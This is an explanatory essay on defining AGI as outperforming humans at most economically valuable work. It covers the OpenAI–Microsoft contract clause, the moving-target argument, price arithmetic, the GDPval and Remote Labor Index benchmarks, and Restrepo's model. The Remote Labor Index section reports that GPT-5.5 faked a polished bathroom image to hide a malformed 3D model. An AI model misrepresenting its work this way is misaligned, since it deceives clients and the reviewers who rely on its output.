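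Marcus's example is less clear-cut if the machines replace every job. New kinds of work keep appearing, so somebody has to keep building new specialised systems. If machines did that job too, the whole collection could adapt to almost any new work, and it would be odd to deny that it was general. But the objection succeeds against the wording of OpenAI's charter, which requires only "most" work, because the collection could qualify while human engineers still built the specialised systems.

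How much the extra condition of generality matters depends on what the definition is for. It is needed to determine whether a machine has general intelligence, but it matters less for measuring the effects of job losses. A call-centre worker replaced by a narrow program is no better off than one replaced by a general program, and the finance ministry loses the same tax revenue.

### The clause in the Microsoft contract

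A version of the charter's sentence also had legal force for almost seven years. In July 2019, when Microsoft first invested in OpenAI, OpenAI announced that it would license some of its "pre-AGI technologies", with Microsoft as its preferred partner for selling them. The companies' contract became public years later as an exhibit in Elon Musk's lawsuit against Altman. *Microsoft and OpenAI's definition of AGI was just revealed* (2026) reports that the contract defines AGI as "a highly autonomous system that outperforms humans at most economically valuable work". This definition puts the charter's wording in the singular but leaves its other gaps unfilled.

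OpenAI's board had the right to decide when the company had reached AGI, and Microsoft's licence did not cover AGI itself. These terms were meant to prevent one profit-driven company from having sole control of a technology that might change the world, according to The Decoder's *Microsoft is reportedly barred from building its own AGI until 2030*. The Information reported that Microsoft's executives had few reservations about the terms in 2019 because people in the industry regarded AGI as a fantasy.

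The gaps in the definition mattered more once AGI seemed less remote. OpenAI's board could make it easier to declare AGI and end Microsoft's rights by measuring work by pay and excluding physical jobs, or harder by including jobs such as dishwashing. Fortune reported that Microsoft worried about a premature declaration. The contract also barred Microsoft from developing its own AGI until 2030, according to a Wall Street Journal report cited by The Decoder, so the same loose wording limited what Microsoft could build.

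When Microsoft invested a further $10 billion in OpenAI in 2023, the two companies had added a provision for "Sufficient AGI" to their agreement. Microsoft's exclusive rights would end if OpenAI's board determined that OpenAI's AI could generate the maximum profits to which investors were entitled, which totaled about $100 billion according to documents that The Information described in December 2024. The AI only had to be able to earn this money, and Microsoft had to approve the method for determining whether it could.

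By mid-2025 Microsoft wanted to remove the clause, and OpenAI was refusing. Altman was suggesting that AGI was close. Satya Nadella, Microsoft's chief executive, dismissed such talk as "AGI hype" and said the real test would be world economic growth of 10% a year. According to The Decoder, one compromise under discussion was to replace AGI with superintelligence in the contract. This would have set a higher threshold and postponed the argument, but the companies would then have had to define superintelligence.

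The agreement OpenAI and Microsoft signed in October 2025 let OpenAI declare that it had reached AGI but required an independent panel of experts to verify the claim. After verification, Microsoft's rights would no longer be exclusive, OpenAI could offer its models to developers through other cloud services, and OpenAI would stop paying Microsoft a share of its revenue (OpenAI, 2025). Microsoft's access to OpenAI's confidential research methods would end then or in 2030, whichever came first. Microsoft would keep its rights to models and products until 2032 even if OpenAI reached AGI, so it had less to lose from a declaration than before.

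Microsoft could now pursue AGI on its own. If it used OpenAI's technology to do so before AGI was declared, its models would have to stay within limits on computing power. Engineers can measure computing power, so those limits did not depend on anyone's view of intelligence.

The panel's task was much less clear. The Decoder pointed out that the companies did not disclose who would sit on it, what criteria it would use or how it would define AGI. An independent panel can protect one company from the other's self-interest, but the 2019 wording has several defensible readings, and the experts would have had to choose one, just as the board would.

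They never had to, because the companies amended the agreement again on 27 April 2026. OpenAI (2026) announced that its payments to Microsoft would continue through 2030, up to a fixed total, "independent of OpenAI's technology progress". Microsoft's licence would run through 2032 but would no longer be exclusive. The announcement does not mention AGI, so Willison inferred from the quoted phrase that the clause no longer applied. Brockman's remark in September that AGI was no longer a contractual trigger confirms this. The amendment replaced the definition of AGI with two dates and a cap on payments, which an accountant can check.

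### Why profit is a poor measure of capability

The profit threshold made some sense as a contract term. Investors who had taken a large risk wanted their return before their rights lapsed, and the threshold protected that return. Treating it as a definition of AGI is a problem.

Marcus remarks that if $100 billion in profits is enough, Apple's iPhones achieved AGI long ago. His example is an objection to defining AGI by profit alone, but the contract may not have used such a definition. The Decoder's *The true definition of AGI is maximum returns* describes the profits as added to the charter's condition that AGI outperform humans, in which case no phone could qualify. The later account of "Sufficient AGI" mentions only the profits.

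Profit can also be low when a system is highly capable. If five companies have equally good systems, competition will push prices down towards the cost of running them, and most of the benefit will go to customers. A company might also keep its best system for internal use, or spend everything it earns on building the next one. The Decoder reported that OpenAI was losing money in December 2024 and did not expect an annual profit until 2029. Even if OpenAI had built a machine in 2025 that could do every office job, it might still have lost money that year.

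The contract's wording avoided part of this problem. The AI only had to be capable of generating the profits, so nobody would have had to wait for the money to arrive. But someone would have had to forecast the profits, which depend on prices, competitors and laws as well as on the AI. Two identical systems could be judged differently on whether they were AGI because one had a monopoly and the other had rivals.

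The threshold also moved for reasons unrelated to AI. Microsoft's share of it was $92 billion, the target return on a $13 billion investment, according to a January 2023 memo that came up at the Musk trial. California Insider reported that the target was to rise with inflation and by a further 20% a year from 2025. Musk's lawyer noted that the 20% increases alone would more than double it in less than four years. A system that barely qualified at the start of that period would have fallen far short by the end, without becoming any less capable. If Microsoft had invested half as much on the same terms, its target for the same system would have been half as high.

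## Whether "most economically valuable work" is a moving target

Microsoft's profit threshold was scheduled to rise. The charter's standard may also change, even without a schedule, because AI can change which work is valuable. Julian Togelius, a professor at New York University, calls AGI a convenient fiction, according to NYU's *AGI's ETA*. He has argued that such changes ruin the charter's definition.

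### Togelius's argument

Togelius (2024), in *On the "economic definition" of AGI*, starts from the charter's wording and argues roughly as follows:

1. When machines outperform people at some kind of work, that work stops being so valuable.
2. People mostly stop doing it and find other work that somebody will pay for.
3. Machines are not better than people at the new work, since people took it up in response to what machines could already do.

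The valuable work at any time is therefore mostly work that machines have not taken. Togelius calls this "the ultimate moving goalpost phenomenon for AI". As evidence, he says that nobody a thousand years ago could have imagined that so few people would farm, or that so many would be management consultants, rheumatologists and software developers.

Every's *Toward a Definition of AGI* calls OpenAI's definition "an ever-receding target" because people will invent new jobs that they do together with AI, and those jobs will become the next benchmark. Sun (2025), reporting on Altman's CNBC interview that August, notes a similar problem with defining AGI as doing a large amount of the world's work, since the nature of work keeps changing.

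This differs from the "AI effect", which The Decoder's *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman says ChatGPT would have passed for an AGI* explains with a remark by the computer scientist Larry Tesler: "AI is anything that has not been done yet." The AI effect is a change of opinion, which people could resist by writing down their standard in advance. Togelius argues that the standard can move even if everyone keeps the same wording, because the economy it describes has changed.

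A few months later, Togelius (2025) reached what looks like the opposite conclusion in *Stop talking about AGI, it's lazy and misleading*, arguing that on a literal reading "we have reached AGI several times in the history of civilization". The two conclusions differ because they count the work people do at different dates. A new machine may already do most of the work people did before it arrived, but it never does most of the work they do afterwards.

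The claim about history is exaggerated. Togelius's best version of the economic definition covers 90% of economically important tasks and excludes physical ones. His examples of work that technology took over are copying manuscripts, typesetting and spellchecking, which together were never close to 90% of non-physical work. Farm machinery replaced far more labour, but that labour was physical, and a tractor with a driver is not "highly autonomous", as the charter requires.

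His argument that AI can never catch up is strongest as a point of logic. Suppose "work" means only the work people still do, and people keep doing only the work they do better than machines. To count as AGI, a system would have to outperform people at most of that work, but by assumption they outperform it at all of it. Making the system more capable wouldn't help, because if it became better than people at everything, there would be no human work left to compare it with. This version of the definition therefore contradicts itself.

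Both assumptions are open to challenge. Work can have economic value whoever or whatever does it, and the charter does not limit the phrase to work that people still do. People also don't leave a job the moment a better machine appears. On the day a company releases a new system, everyone is still doing the previous day's work, and the system could outperform them at most of it. (Some people may also keep work that machines could do better, for reasons that depend on how jobs differ from tasks.)

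### English farming

Farming is the usual example of how much the mix of work can change. *How important was agriculture before and during the Industrial Revolution?* (Shaw-Taylor, 2024) reports that agriculture employed 78% of men in England and Wales in 1381, 64% in 1601, 47% in 1701, 28% in 1851 and 11% in 1911. *The Sectoral Distribution of the Labour Force and Labour Productivity in Britain* (Broadberry, Campbell and van Leeuwen, 2011) estimates that agriculture's share of the whole labour force, including women, fell from around 60% in 1381 to less than a quarter in 1851. Farming now produces 0.6% of the United Kingdom's economic output, according to Defra's *Agriculture in the United Kingdom 2025* (2025), although farmland still covers 69% of the country.

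In the Middle Ages, "most work," measured by number of workers, would have meant farming. Machines now do most of what those workers did by hand, but nobody would say that a combine harvester outperforms people at most economically valuable work. The phrase therefore needs a date to make clear which period's work it covers.

It is weaker evidence that machines caused the change. Farming fell below half of men's employment by 1701, before the age of factories and farm machinery. Shaw-Taylor (2025), in *When did England and Wales industrialise?*, finds that most of the move into industry happened between about 1550 and 1700, as each farm worker produced more food and more men became weavers, shoemakers and builders. Most of their new work was low-tech and hand-powered. The mix of work can therefore change a great deal without machines outperforming people, so a definition based on "most economically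 valuable work" needs a date even if Togelius's account of why the mix changes is rejected.

Broadberry and colleagues found that farm goods became much more expensive relative to industrial goods between 1700 and 1851. This is compatible with Togelius's first premise, since factories were making industrial goods with far less labour. But it also illustrates how the price of one kind of work depends on what is happening to all the others.

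The choice between counting workers and counting value mattered then too. Around 1700, nearly half of men worked in farming, but farming produced only 26% of the economy's value.

### How a price cut changes a task's share of spending

The premise that automated work loses its value is a claim about prices and demand, so it can be tested with some arithmetic. Imagine an economy with ten tasks, on which buyers spend equal amounts. AI takes over six of the tasks and cuts their price to one hundredth, while the price of the other four stays the same. The six tasks started with 60% of all spending. A standard formula in economics gives the share of each task afterwards:

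$$s_i = \frac{a_i\,p_i^{\,1-\sigma}}{\sum_j a_j\,p_j^{\,1-\sigma}}$$

- *s*ᵢ is task *i*'s share of spending after prices change.
- *a*ᵢ is its share at the start, which is 0.1 for every task here.
- *p*ᵢ is its new price as a fraction of the old one: 0.01 for the six AI tasks and 1 for the others.
- σ (sigma) is the elasticity of substitution, which measures how readily buyers switch to whatever has become cheaper.

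With σ = 0.5, the price term for an AI task is the square root of 0.01, or 0.1. Each of the six AI tasks therefore contributes 0.01 to the sum, and each of the other four still contributes 0.1. The AI tasks' share is 0.06 divided by 0.46, or about 13%.

| σ | Amount bought of each AI task, compared with each human task | AI tasks' share of spending |
|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 4 times as much | 6% |
| 0.5 | 10 times as much | 13% |
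| 1 | 100 times as much | 60% |
| 2 | 10,000 times as much | 99% |

The results in the table depend on how much more people buy when prices fall. If something becomes a hundred times cheaper, total spending on it falls unless people buy at least a hundred times as much. With a low σ they don't, because the tasks are used together, like the parts of a car, and cheaper tyres don't lead people to put more of them on each car. Buyers spend the savings on the tasks that are still expensive. With a high σ, the cheap tasks can replace the expensive ones, so buyers switch away from the human tasks and nearly all the money goes to AI.

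Togelius's first premise therefore holds if σ is below 1 and fails if it is above 1. At exactly 1, the share depends only on how many tasks machines have taken over. *AI, Automation, and Fiscal Pressure* (2026) uses this special case in its main model, where labour's share of costs in each sector is the fraction of tasks not automated. For any other σ, the share also depends on wages and the cost of machines.

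Most of the historical evidence points to a low value. Jones and Tonetti (2026), in *Past Automation and Future A.I.*, use 0.3. They note that computers' share of income in American private business rose to about 4.3% around 2000 and has since fallen to 3.0%, even though a chip now has 50 million times as many transistors as in the 1970s. Computing became so cheap that people spend a smaller share of their income on it while using far more.

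AI might not follow that pattern. *Comment on Barnett 2025* describes an attempt to estimate σ from the shift to remote work during the COVID pandemic, on the assumption that AI could automate roughly the tasks people can do remotely. Barnett's range is 0.5 to 10. If the remote workforce grew a thousandfold, output would at most triple at the low end of that range and would rise 300-fold at the high end. The range is too wide to tell whether cheap AI work would shrink to a small part of the economy or take over nearly all of it.

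Work can also be important even if people spend little on it. Water, for example, is cheap but essential. Gulf Times' *AI will not supercharge GDP growth* cites the economist Martin Feldstein's observation that telecommunications' share of the economy had hardly changed while smartphones became thousands of times more powerful than the biggest computers of the 1960s. "Economically valuable" can mean useful or expensive, and Togelius's first premise is about work becoming less expensive.

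### Whether the new work stays human

So far, people have kept finding new work. Noahpinion's *Plentiful, high-paying jobs in the age of AI* argues that new human tasks seem to have appeared faster than machines have replaced old ones. In some economists' models, researchers invent new tasks about as quickly as others automate existing ones, which would explain why workers' share of income stayed fairly stable for most of the twentieth century.

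But the machines in this history could not learn a new trade. A threshing machine could replace farm workers, but it could not go on to do a rheumatologist's job. *Four ways econ makes people dumber re future AI* (2025) uses AGI to mean a future AI that can learn new skills and operate unfamiliar robots after very little practice. If people invented a new kind of work, such a system could learn it too, perhaps sooner than they could.

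The weakest part of Togelius's argument is his view that it is "preposterous" to claim that any technology would be better than people at whatever work they came up with in response to it. This view is reasonable for a tractor or a spellchecker, but applying it to every possible technology comes close to assuming that nobody can build a machine with general intelligence, which a definition of AGI is supposed to leave open. *AI and jobs. A review of theory, estimates, and evidence* (2025) also treats such a machine as an exception, since wages' share of income collapses only if machines can eventually do all jobs.

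### Fixing the mix of work at a date

The simplest way to stop the target from moving is to tie the definition to a date. Togelius considers defining AGI as a system that can do 90% of the tasks that were economically valuable in January 2025. He accepts that this is "a viable definition of something", but objects that AGI will mean something else the next year and that he expected such a famous concept to be "a little less ephemeral".

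His objection applies to a definition that people update every year, but not to one tied to a fixed date. If OpenAI had defined AGI in its charter by "most of the work that people were paid for in 2018," the meaning would be the same today. Statisticians do something similar when they measure inflation with a fixed basket of goods. They eventually have to replace the basket as it goes out of date, but they can publish both versions and label each one.

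Researchers also hold the mix of tasks fixed on purpose. *When Do AI Gains Become Broadly Shareable?* (2025) stress-tests whether AI could still pay for broad transfers of money to the public if it automated only a set share of tasks and no new tasks appeared. These assumptions are unrealistic as a forecast, but they give the test a stable starting point.

Defining AGI by the work of a fixed date makes it relative to a period, as Togelius says. He imagines taking a language model back to the distant past, along with a computer and a big battery. It could give advice, but it couldn't milk the cows or bring in the harvest, and a poor economy can support only a few advisers. A system that did all of today's office work would fail a test based on the work of 1381 and might pass one based on the work of 2025. Since the machine would be identical in both cases, this is awkward for a measure of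 intelligence, but it isn't a problem for someone who wants to know how the machine would affect a particular workforce.

Togelius also considers the opposite fix, requiring a system to do 90% of today's valuable tasks and all those that become important later. He objects that nobody could test this without waiting decades to find out what the later tasks are. He is right that no test could prove a system meets this requirement, but evaluators could still collect evidence by giving it unfamiliar jobs, as in the Turing-AGI Test. That again turns a definition about work into one about learning.

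### Measuring after the economy adjusts

Under one proposal from an online discussion of the charter, AI would count as AGI if it could still do more than half of the valuable work after prices had changed and people had found other jobs. Wages would then be far below half of national income, and AI's earnings would be above half. This test sensibly excludes farm machinery, which does a great deal of work but earns a tiny part of national income.

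The proposal equates this with AI doing more than half of all tasks, but the two are equivalent only when σ = 1. In the ten-task economy with σ = 0.5, AI does six tasks and gets 13% of spending. Even if it did nine of the ten, it would get only 47%.

Aghion, Jones and Jones (2017), in *Artificial Intelligence and Economic Growth*, show how extreme the gap can become. In their model, when σ is below 1, automating more tasks raises the machines' share of income, while falling prices lower it. In one simulation, machines take over a constant fraction of the remaining human tasks every year, until almost none are left. Yet the machines' share levels off at about a third, and workers earn the other two thirds, because the few tasks they do are essential and expensive. This economy would never have AGI under the after-adjustment definition, even though machines do nearly everything in it.

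The present economy is also far from meeting the definition. Jones (2026), in *A.I. and Our Economic Future*, puts capital's share of income at 38.2%, including buildings, vehicles and every other kind of machine. AI accounts for only a small part of that share.

A reply in the same discussion argues for using present-day values instead. Suppose somebody in 1800 could telephone the year 2025 and ask what share of the economy went to mechanised farming and what share to top hats. The caller would hear that both were tiny and conclude that neither was going to matter much. But farming's share is small because machines made food cheap, while top hats' share is small because hardly anyone wants one. Spending after the economy has adjusted doesn't show this difference. Measured against the work of 1800, mechanised farming would look enormous.

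The person who made that reply was worried about a future in which AI does all remote work at almost no cost while human physical labor remains valuable. Under the after-adjustment measure, this might not count as AGI at all. The counterargument is that people living then wouldn't say they had AGI, because AI still couldn't do most of what they did all day. A present-day baseline also has a problem, because ordinary software could take over most of today's tasks one by one over fifty years and meet the definition without anyone noticing AGI arrive.

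Using "present-day values" also requires choosing which quantities to value, because the amounts people buy change along with the prices. In the ten-task economy with σ = 0.5, the same AI can do 60% of the original mix of work, receives 13% of spending after the price cut, and produces 94% of the new output valued at the old prices. The last figure is so high because buyers now get ten times as much of each AI task as of each human task.

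### AGI as an economic term

Some critics think AGI fails as a scientific idea regardless of how work is priced. The philosopher Shannon Vallor compares general intelligence to phlogiston, the substance chemists once believed burning things gave off. In her view, researchers now explain intelligence better as a range of separate capabilities, so the general term refers to nothing real.

4gravitons' *AGI Is an Economic Term, Not a Computer Science Term* largely accepts this but argues that AGI still makes sense as the name of a product. It compares the term to "word processor", which is not a scientific category either. Processing words involves many capabilities, some of which typewriters already had, and people still earn a living by writing. Everyone still knows what a word processor is, because it does a set of office tasks that once took a great deal of labour. AGI would be a machine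 that does a much broader set of tasks, enough that employers would use it instead of hiring people to think.

The comparison also helps with the problem that the most economically valuable work changes over time. Word processors changed what secretaries do, but people still called the products word processors after the typing pools closed. The name refers to the tasks the product was built to take over, and that meaning didn't change when those tasks became cheap.

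It is less clear that the tasks AGI would cover form a natural group. 4gravitons observes that a decent number of intellectual tasks seem to go together, and a program that can draft a report can usually summarise one. But GPT-6 Astra did far better at research mathematics than at command-line work, which suggests that tasks group differently for machines than for people. AGI is coherent as an economic term, but it remains incomplete until someone lists the tasks it covers.

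Other writers prefer milestones that don't depend on the mix of work in the economy. An article in Every proposes that AGI arrives when it makes economic sense to keep an AI agent running continuously. This is easy to observe, but one reader objected that servers and fridges also run continuously. Ajeya Cotra, writing in Planned Obsolescence, suggests a more demanding milestone, a population of AI systems, with the chips, robots and power stations they need, that could go on copying itself indefinitely if every human died. Changes in prices or fashions wouldn't affect this milestone. Cotra intends it for people worried about AI taking over the world, and AI could replace most office workers long before reaching it.

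### Which versions are sound

Togelius is right that the charter's sentence has no fixed meaning while the mix of work keeps changing. The sentence is therefore incomplete, but only one way of completing it leads to a contradiction. The others are consistent, although they still need to specify the unit, threshold and cost that the charter leaves out.

| What "most economically valuable work" covers | Status | Question it answers |
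|---|---|---|
| Work people still do after leaving everything AI does better | Contradictory | None, since no AI could ever qualify |
| Valuable work, with no date | Incomplete | It depends on the date the reader assumes |
| The mix of work in a named year | Sound | How much of what people did that year could AI do? |
| The current mix, updated each year | Sound if every claim states its year | How much of today's work could AI do? |
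| Valuable work after prices and jobs have adjusted | Sound | Does most income now go to AI or to people? |
| All work, present and future | Consistent, but nobody can confirm it | Could AI do anything people might ever be paid for? |

A government planning for job losses needs the mix of work in a named year, because it can make that comparison before employers have changed anything. A tax authority forecasting where income will come from in the long run needs the mix after the economy has adjusted. In the ten-task economy with σ = 0.5, the government would find that AI could do 60% of existing work, and the tax authority would find that 87% of spending still went to tasks done by people.

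## Doing a job's tasks, holding the job and replacing the worker

A government that wants to know how much of a year's work AI could do has to decide what it means to "do" a job. Someone who says that AI can replace accountants may be making any of these claims:

- The task claim is that AI can do each of the job's tasks when somebody hands them over.
- The job claim is that AI can carry the whole job, which includes choosing the tasks and answering for the results.
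- The replacement claim is that employers will in fact use AI instead of a person.

A task is one piece of work with a result, such as a tax return. A job is a changing set of tasks that someone is responsible for. An accountant with a quiet week might look for errors in last year's books, which no task list written in advance would include. The replacement claim also depends on whether it refers to feasibility, meaning that AI could do the work at an acceptable cost, or adoption, meaning that employers use it. These distinctions matter for forecasts too, because AI researchers expect machines to be able to do every task much sooner than they expect every job to be automated.

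### A graphic designer's job

Graphic design is a good occupation to work through, because researchers have tested AI on it and its job market is already weakening.

Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, tested models on tasks its own staff do regularly, including graphic design, and graded them by the standards it applies to employees. Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026) report in *We tried to automate Epoch* that Claude Fable 5.1 could usually make an acceptable basic chart in one try. Epoch dropped that task from the test and now partly automates it. But when Epoch gave the same model many examples of its house style and asked for a finished graphic, the model included so much information that the graphic communicated nothing. Epoch's designer produced a clean, simple chart. The claim that a model can do a job's tasks therefore holds for only part of the designer's work.

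The best models met an average of 65% of the standards across all the staff tasks. Hong and colleagues count that as a failure because somebody would still have to find and fix each mistake. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) reports that in November those two newer models and four others still fell short of the employee standard.

Making a better graphic than a designer isn't enough to show that an AI can hold the designer's job. A designer may tell a client that a report doesn't need a chart, or remember that the client hated a similar layout last spring. If a logo turns out to copy a competitor's, the designer can lose the client or be sued. An AI agent might learn to question a request and remember a client's tastes, but it has no money or professional reputation of its own to lose, so a person or company has to answer for its work.

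AI has begun replacing workers anyway. Wilkins (2026), in *Employment Data Now Showing Signs of AI Taking Human Jobs*, lists graphic design among the fields where Goldman Sachs sees AI weakening the job market. OpenAI's *Work at the Frontier*, a study with the freelance marketplace Upwork, found that demand for freelancers' services was shifting, but also that AI-related projects had larger budgets and more hours. Clients can replace a designer with AI before it can hold the designer's job. For example, a café owner who once paid $200 for a logo may accept a worse one that costs almost nothing.

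### GDPval: set tasks from 44 occupations

OpenAI built GDPval to test whether AI can do the tasks of jobs across much of the economy. *GDPval* (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, 2025) covers 44 occupations from the nine sectors that each contribute more than 5% of American economic output. The occupations were chosen for their high total wages and mostly digital work. Together, people in them earn about $3 trillion a year.

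Professionals with an average of 14 years' experience wrote 1,320 tasks based on their own work, 30 for each occupation. Each task includes a request, often some reference files, and a professional's finished work, which took about seven hours on average. For 220 of the tasks, other experts in the same occupation compared the professional's work with a model's, without being told which was which, and picked the better one or called a tie. A comparison took more than an hour, and two experts agreed 71% of the time.

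When OpenAI launched GDPval in 2025, the best model it tested, Claude Opus 4.1, matched or beat the professional on 47.6% of these tasks. *What do “economic value” benchmarks tell us?* (Brand and Burnham, 2026) reports that GPT-5.2 Pro had reached 74% by February 2026. Later models often have scores only on GDPval-AA, an offshoot in which an AI judge compares models with one another. *Claude Opus 5 is a workhorse* reports a score of 1861 for the model on the second version of GDPval-AA. These scores are based on how often models beat each other, so nobody can convert them into the share of tasks a model does as well as a person.

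A score of 74% does not mean that AI could hold 74% of these jobs, because the tasks leave out talking to colleagues, using a company's own software and drawing on unwritten knowledge. The prompts also explain everything the model needs. When Patwardhan and colleagues cut the prompts to 42% of their length, leaving out details such as where to find the data in the files, GPT-5 did worse because it struggled to work out the context.

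They also estimated what it costs to have a person answer for the result. GPT-5 finished the tasks about 90 times as fast as the professionals and at 1/474 of the cost. But an expert needed 109 minutes on average to review its work, compared with 404 minutes to do the task from scratch. Suppose the expert reviews one attempt and redoes the task whenever the model's version is not the better one. The expected time is:

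$$T = M + R + (1-w)H \approx 4.5 + 109 + 0.61 \times 404 \approx 360 \text{ minutes}$$

- *M* is the time the model takes.
- *R* is the time the expert takes to review the result.
- *w* is the share of tasks on which the model's work is better, 39% for GPT-5.
- *H* is the time the expert would take without AI.

The speed-up has shrunk from 90-fold to 1.12-fold. A better model would increase it, but even if the model won every time, the expert would still spend about 114 minutes on each task, most of it checking. To get near the 90-fold figure, an employer would have to stop checking and accept any errors that went unnoticed. Experts who reviewed GPT-5's losing work rated most of it usable or better, but they called about 3% of it catastrophic, a category that includes wrong diagnoses and advice to commit fraud.

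### The Remote Labor Index: whole freelance projects

The Remote Labor Index (RLI) is a harder test from the Center for AI Safety, a research non-profit, and the data company Scale AI (Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues, 2025). It contains 240 projects, most of them work that freelancers on Upwork had already done for clients. They include animations, floor plans, music, games and data analysis. The average project took a professional 29 hours and cost $633, though half cost $200 or less.

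An AI agent gets the client's brief and files and must deliver everything the brief asks for. Three people then compare its work with the freelancer's and vote on whether a reasonable client would accept it as at least as good. They agreed 94% of the time. The share of projects that pass is the automation rate.

The best agent in October 2025, Manus, scored 2.5%. Some failures were crude. An agent delivered an eight-second video instead of an eight-minute one, and a house changed appearance between views. By July 2026 Claude Fable 5 had reached 15.8%, according to the Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation*. Hinchcliffe's *The Looming Labor Cliff* (2026) recounts that in November Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, reported 41.3% for Claude Fable 5.2, about 21.3% for Claude Opus 5.5 and 20.8% for GPT-6 Astra.

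Part of the early rise came from giving agents more time and better tools. Brand and Burnham found that agents in the first round had one hour per project and little suitable software. By July they had up to 24 hours, more than 30 professional programs and a second AI agent to criticise their drafts. But Claude Opus 4.5 scored only about 4% after the time limit was extended and the software improved, so stronger models probably account for much of the progress since.

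An AI that passes a project also isn't necessarily cheaper than a freelancer. In July the testers allowed Fable 5 up to $150 of computing per project. At a 15.8% pass rate, each accepted project would have cost at most about $950, which is more than the average freelancer charged. At a 41.3% pass rate, the maximum falls to about $360. Neither figure includes the time the client spends sorting good work from bad.

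That sorting is hard to automate. The Center for AI Safety built an AI judge that matched human graders on older AI models, but it passed 17.9% of GPT-5.5's projects, while human graders passed 6.25%. In one project, GPT-5.5 used an image generator to fake an attractive picture of a redesigned bathroom. The picture was supposed to come from a 3D model, but that model was malformed, which a client would have discovered only by opening the 3D file.

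### Why the scores differ

| | GDPval | Remote Labor Index |
|---|---|---|
| Work tested | Set tasks, mostly research and writing | Complete projects, mostly with visual or audio results |
| Origin | Experts wrote the tasks for the test | Mostly past freelance projects |
| Average time for a professional | 7 hours | 29 hours |
| What graders decide | Which piece of work is better, or a tie | Whether a client would accept the AI's work as at least as good |
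| Best score at launch in 2025 | 47.6% | 2.5% |
| Best score in February 2026 | 74% | 4% |

Much of the gap comes from differences in the kind of work tested. GDPval tasks mostly produce text, spreadsheets and slides, where language models are strong. RLI projects usually require an agent to operate design software and look critically at what it has made. Even in 2025, agents passed some RLI projects that involved report writing, logos or code for charts. A project can also fail because one file is missing or its parts don't match, however good the rest is.

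Brand and Burnham also point to the length of the projects. This seems less important, because the Center for AI Safety later found that agents did no worse on RLI projects that took people longer. A model can take minutes to make digital art that would take a person many hours, but it may be unable to write down a tune by ear, which a musician can do quickly. On GDPval, though, models did worse on longer tasks.

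Neither test covers a whole job. Mazeika and colleagues excluded projects that involve dealing with a client or working in a team, so an agent could score 100% without finding a customer, negotiating a brief or handling a complaint. Brand and Burnham expect AI that scores highly on such tests to change jobs more than eliminate them, with people spending more time delegating and checking. The Epoch tests come closer to testing the job claim because models must gather context as an employee would, but Epoch still chose the tasks.

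### Why employers may keep people AI could replace

Even if AI passed every test, employers could still have reasons to keep people. The one economists cite most is comparative advantage, David Ricardo's principle that two parties gain from dividing up work even if one is better at everything, as long as they differ in what they give up to do each task.

Imagine a studio that sells illustrations and product descriptions. It has one AI system and one illustrator, each available for eight hours a day.

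| | Illustrations per hour | Descriptions per hour |
|---|---|---|
| AI system | 3 | 12 |
| Illustrator | 1 | 1 |

The AI is better at both tasks, but the studio gets more done if the illustrator does the drawing. Each illustration takes the AI as long as four descriptions, but takes the illustrator only as long as one. If the studio needs eight illustrations a day and the AI makes them, they take it 2 hours 40 minutes. It then has time for 64 descriptions and the illustrator writes eight, for a total of 72. If the illustrator makes the illustrations instead, the AI can write 96 descriptions.

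The example works only because AI time is scarce. If the studio could rent more of it at $30 an hour, the eight illustrations would cost $80, and the studio would have no reason to pay the illustrator more than that for the day. At $3 an hour, the limit would be $8. Comparative advantage means people can still do something useful, but it doesn't guarantee them a living wage.

Limited computing power can protect jobs that AI can do. A company with a fixed number of chips will use them where they make the most money, which may not be in replacing its lowest-paid staff.

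Law is a separate obstacle to replacing workers. In many places a licensed architect or engineer has to sign building plans, even if AI drew them. A firm could still have AI do all the drawing and keep one architect to check and sign, so licensing may protect only a few of the profession's jobs. Liability can also preserve jobs where no licence is required. If a bad drawing could cost a firm millions, it may want an employee to review the drawings even when the AI makes fewer errors than people do.

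Some customers also want a person to do the work. Someone who books a live pianist usually isn't looking for the most accurate performance. And managers may keep staff for reasons that have little to do with output, a view sceptics express in Lichtenberg's *The AI layoff wave never arrived in 2026* (2026).

### Restrepo's model of an economy with AGI

The Yale economist Pascual Restrepo has worked out what these limits imply if AI can do everything. Restrepo (2025), in *We Won’t be Missed*, defines AGI as the knowledge of how to turn computing power, or compute, into every kind of useful work. Having that knowledge is different from having enough computers to use it. For each kind of work, ω, the amount that gets done is:

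$$X(\omega) = L(\omega) + \frac{Q(\omega)}{\alpha(\omega)}$$

- *X* is the amount of the work done.
- *L* is the amount people do.
- *Q* is the compute assigned to the work.
- α is the compute needed to replace one unit of human work.

If α is infinite, computers cannot do the work at all. AGI arrives when α is finite for every kind of work, including physical work, which computers do by controlling machines. α may still be so high that nobody would use a computer. Restrepo's definition requires only that computers be able to do the work, so an economy could have AGI while most people kept their jobs. In a July 2025 draft of the chapter, Restrepo adds that AGI need not be superintelligent.

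He treats the human touch as a matter of cost too. If a machine is a worse therapist than a person, enough compute could make up for it with, say, constant availability and the skills of the world's best therapists. That is plausible for patients who want to get better, but less convincing where the customer is paying specifically for a human being, as with the pianist.

The model divides work into two kinds. Bottleneck work, such as producing food and energy or advancing science, has to expand for the economy to keep growing. Otherwise, its price rises without limit. Supplementary work can stay at the same level while everything else grows. Restrepo's possible examples of supplementary work include hospitality, the arts, customer support and design, so the graphic designer might be in this group.

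He then assumes that compute grows without limit and that markets are competitive. In the long run, machines take on all bottleneck work, and comparative advantage doesn't leave people a bottleneck of their own. If energy production depended on people alone, for example, a fixed workforce would hold back an otherwise expanding economy, and eventually it would be worth using compute to produce energy as well. People may go on working alongside the machines, and some supplementary work may stay entirely human because automating it isn't worth the compute.

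Once machines do all the bottleneck work, an hour of human labour is worth the compute it saves:

$$W = A \times \text{CEU}$$

*W* is the wage, *A* is the extra output from one more unit of compute, and CEU, or compute-equivalent units, is the compute needed to replace the worker in the most computationally demanding work that person can do. If replacing a technician for an hour takes five units, and each unit could otherwise produce $8 of output, the technician earns $40 an hour. People in supplementary work that has not been automated earn less than this limit, because employers would automate the work if the wage were higher.

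The technician's wage stays at $40 however rich the economy becomes. With 100 such workers and 500 units of compute, half of all income goes to labour and half to compute. With 49,500 units, labour's share falls to 1%, though wages are unchanged, and in the long run it goes to zero.

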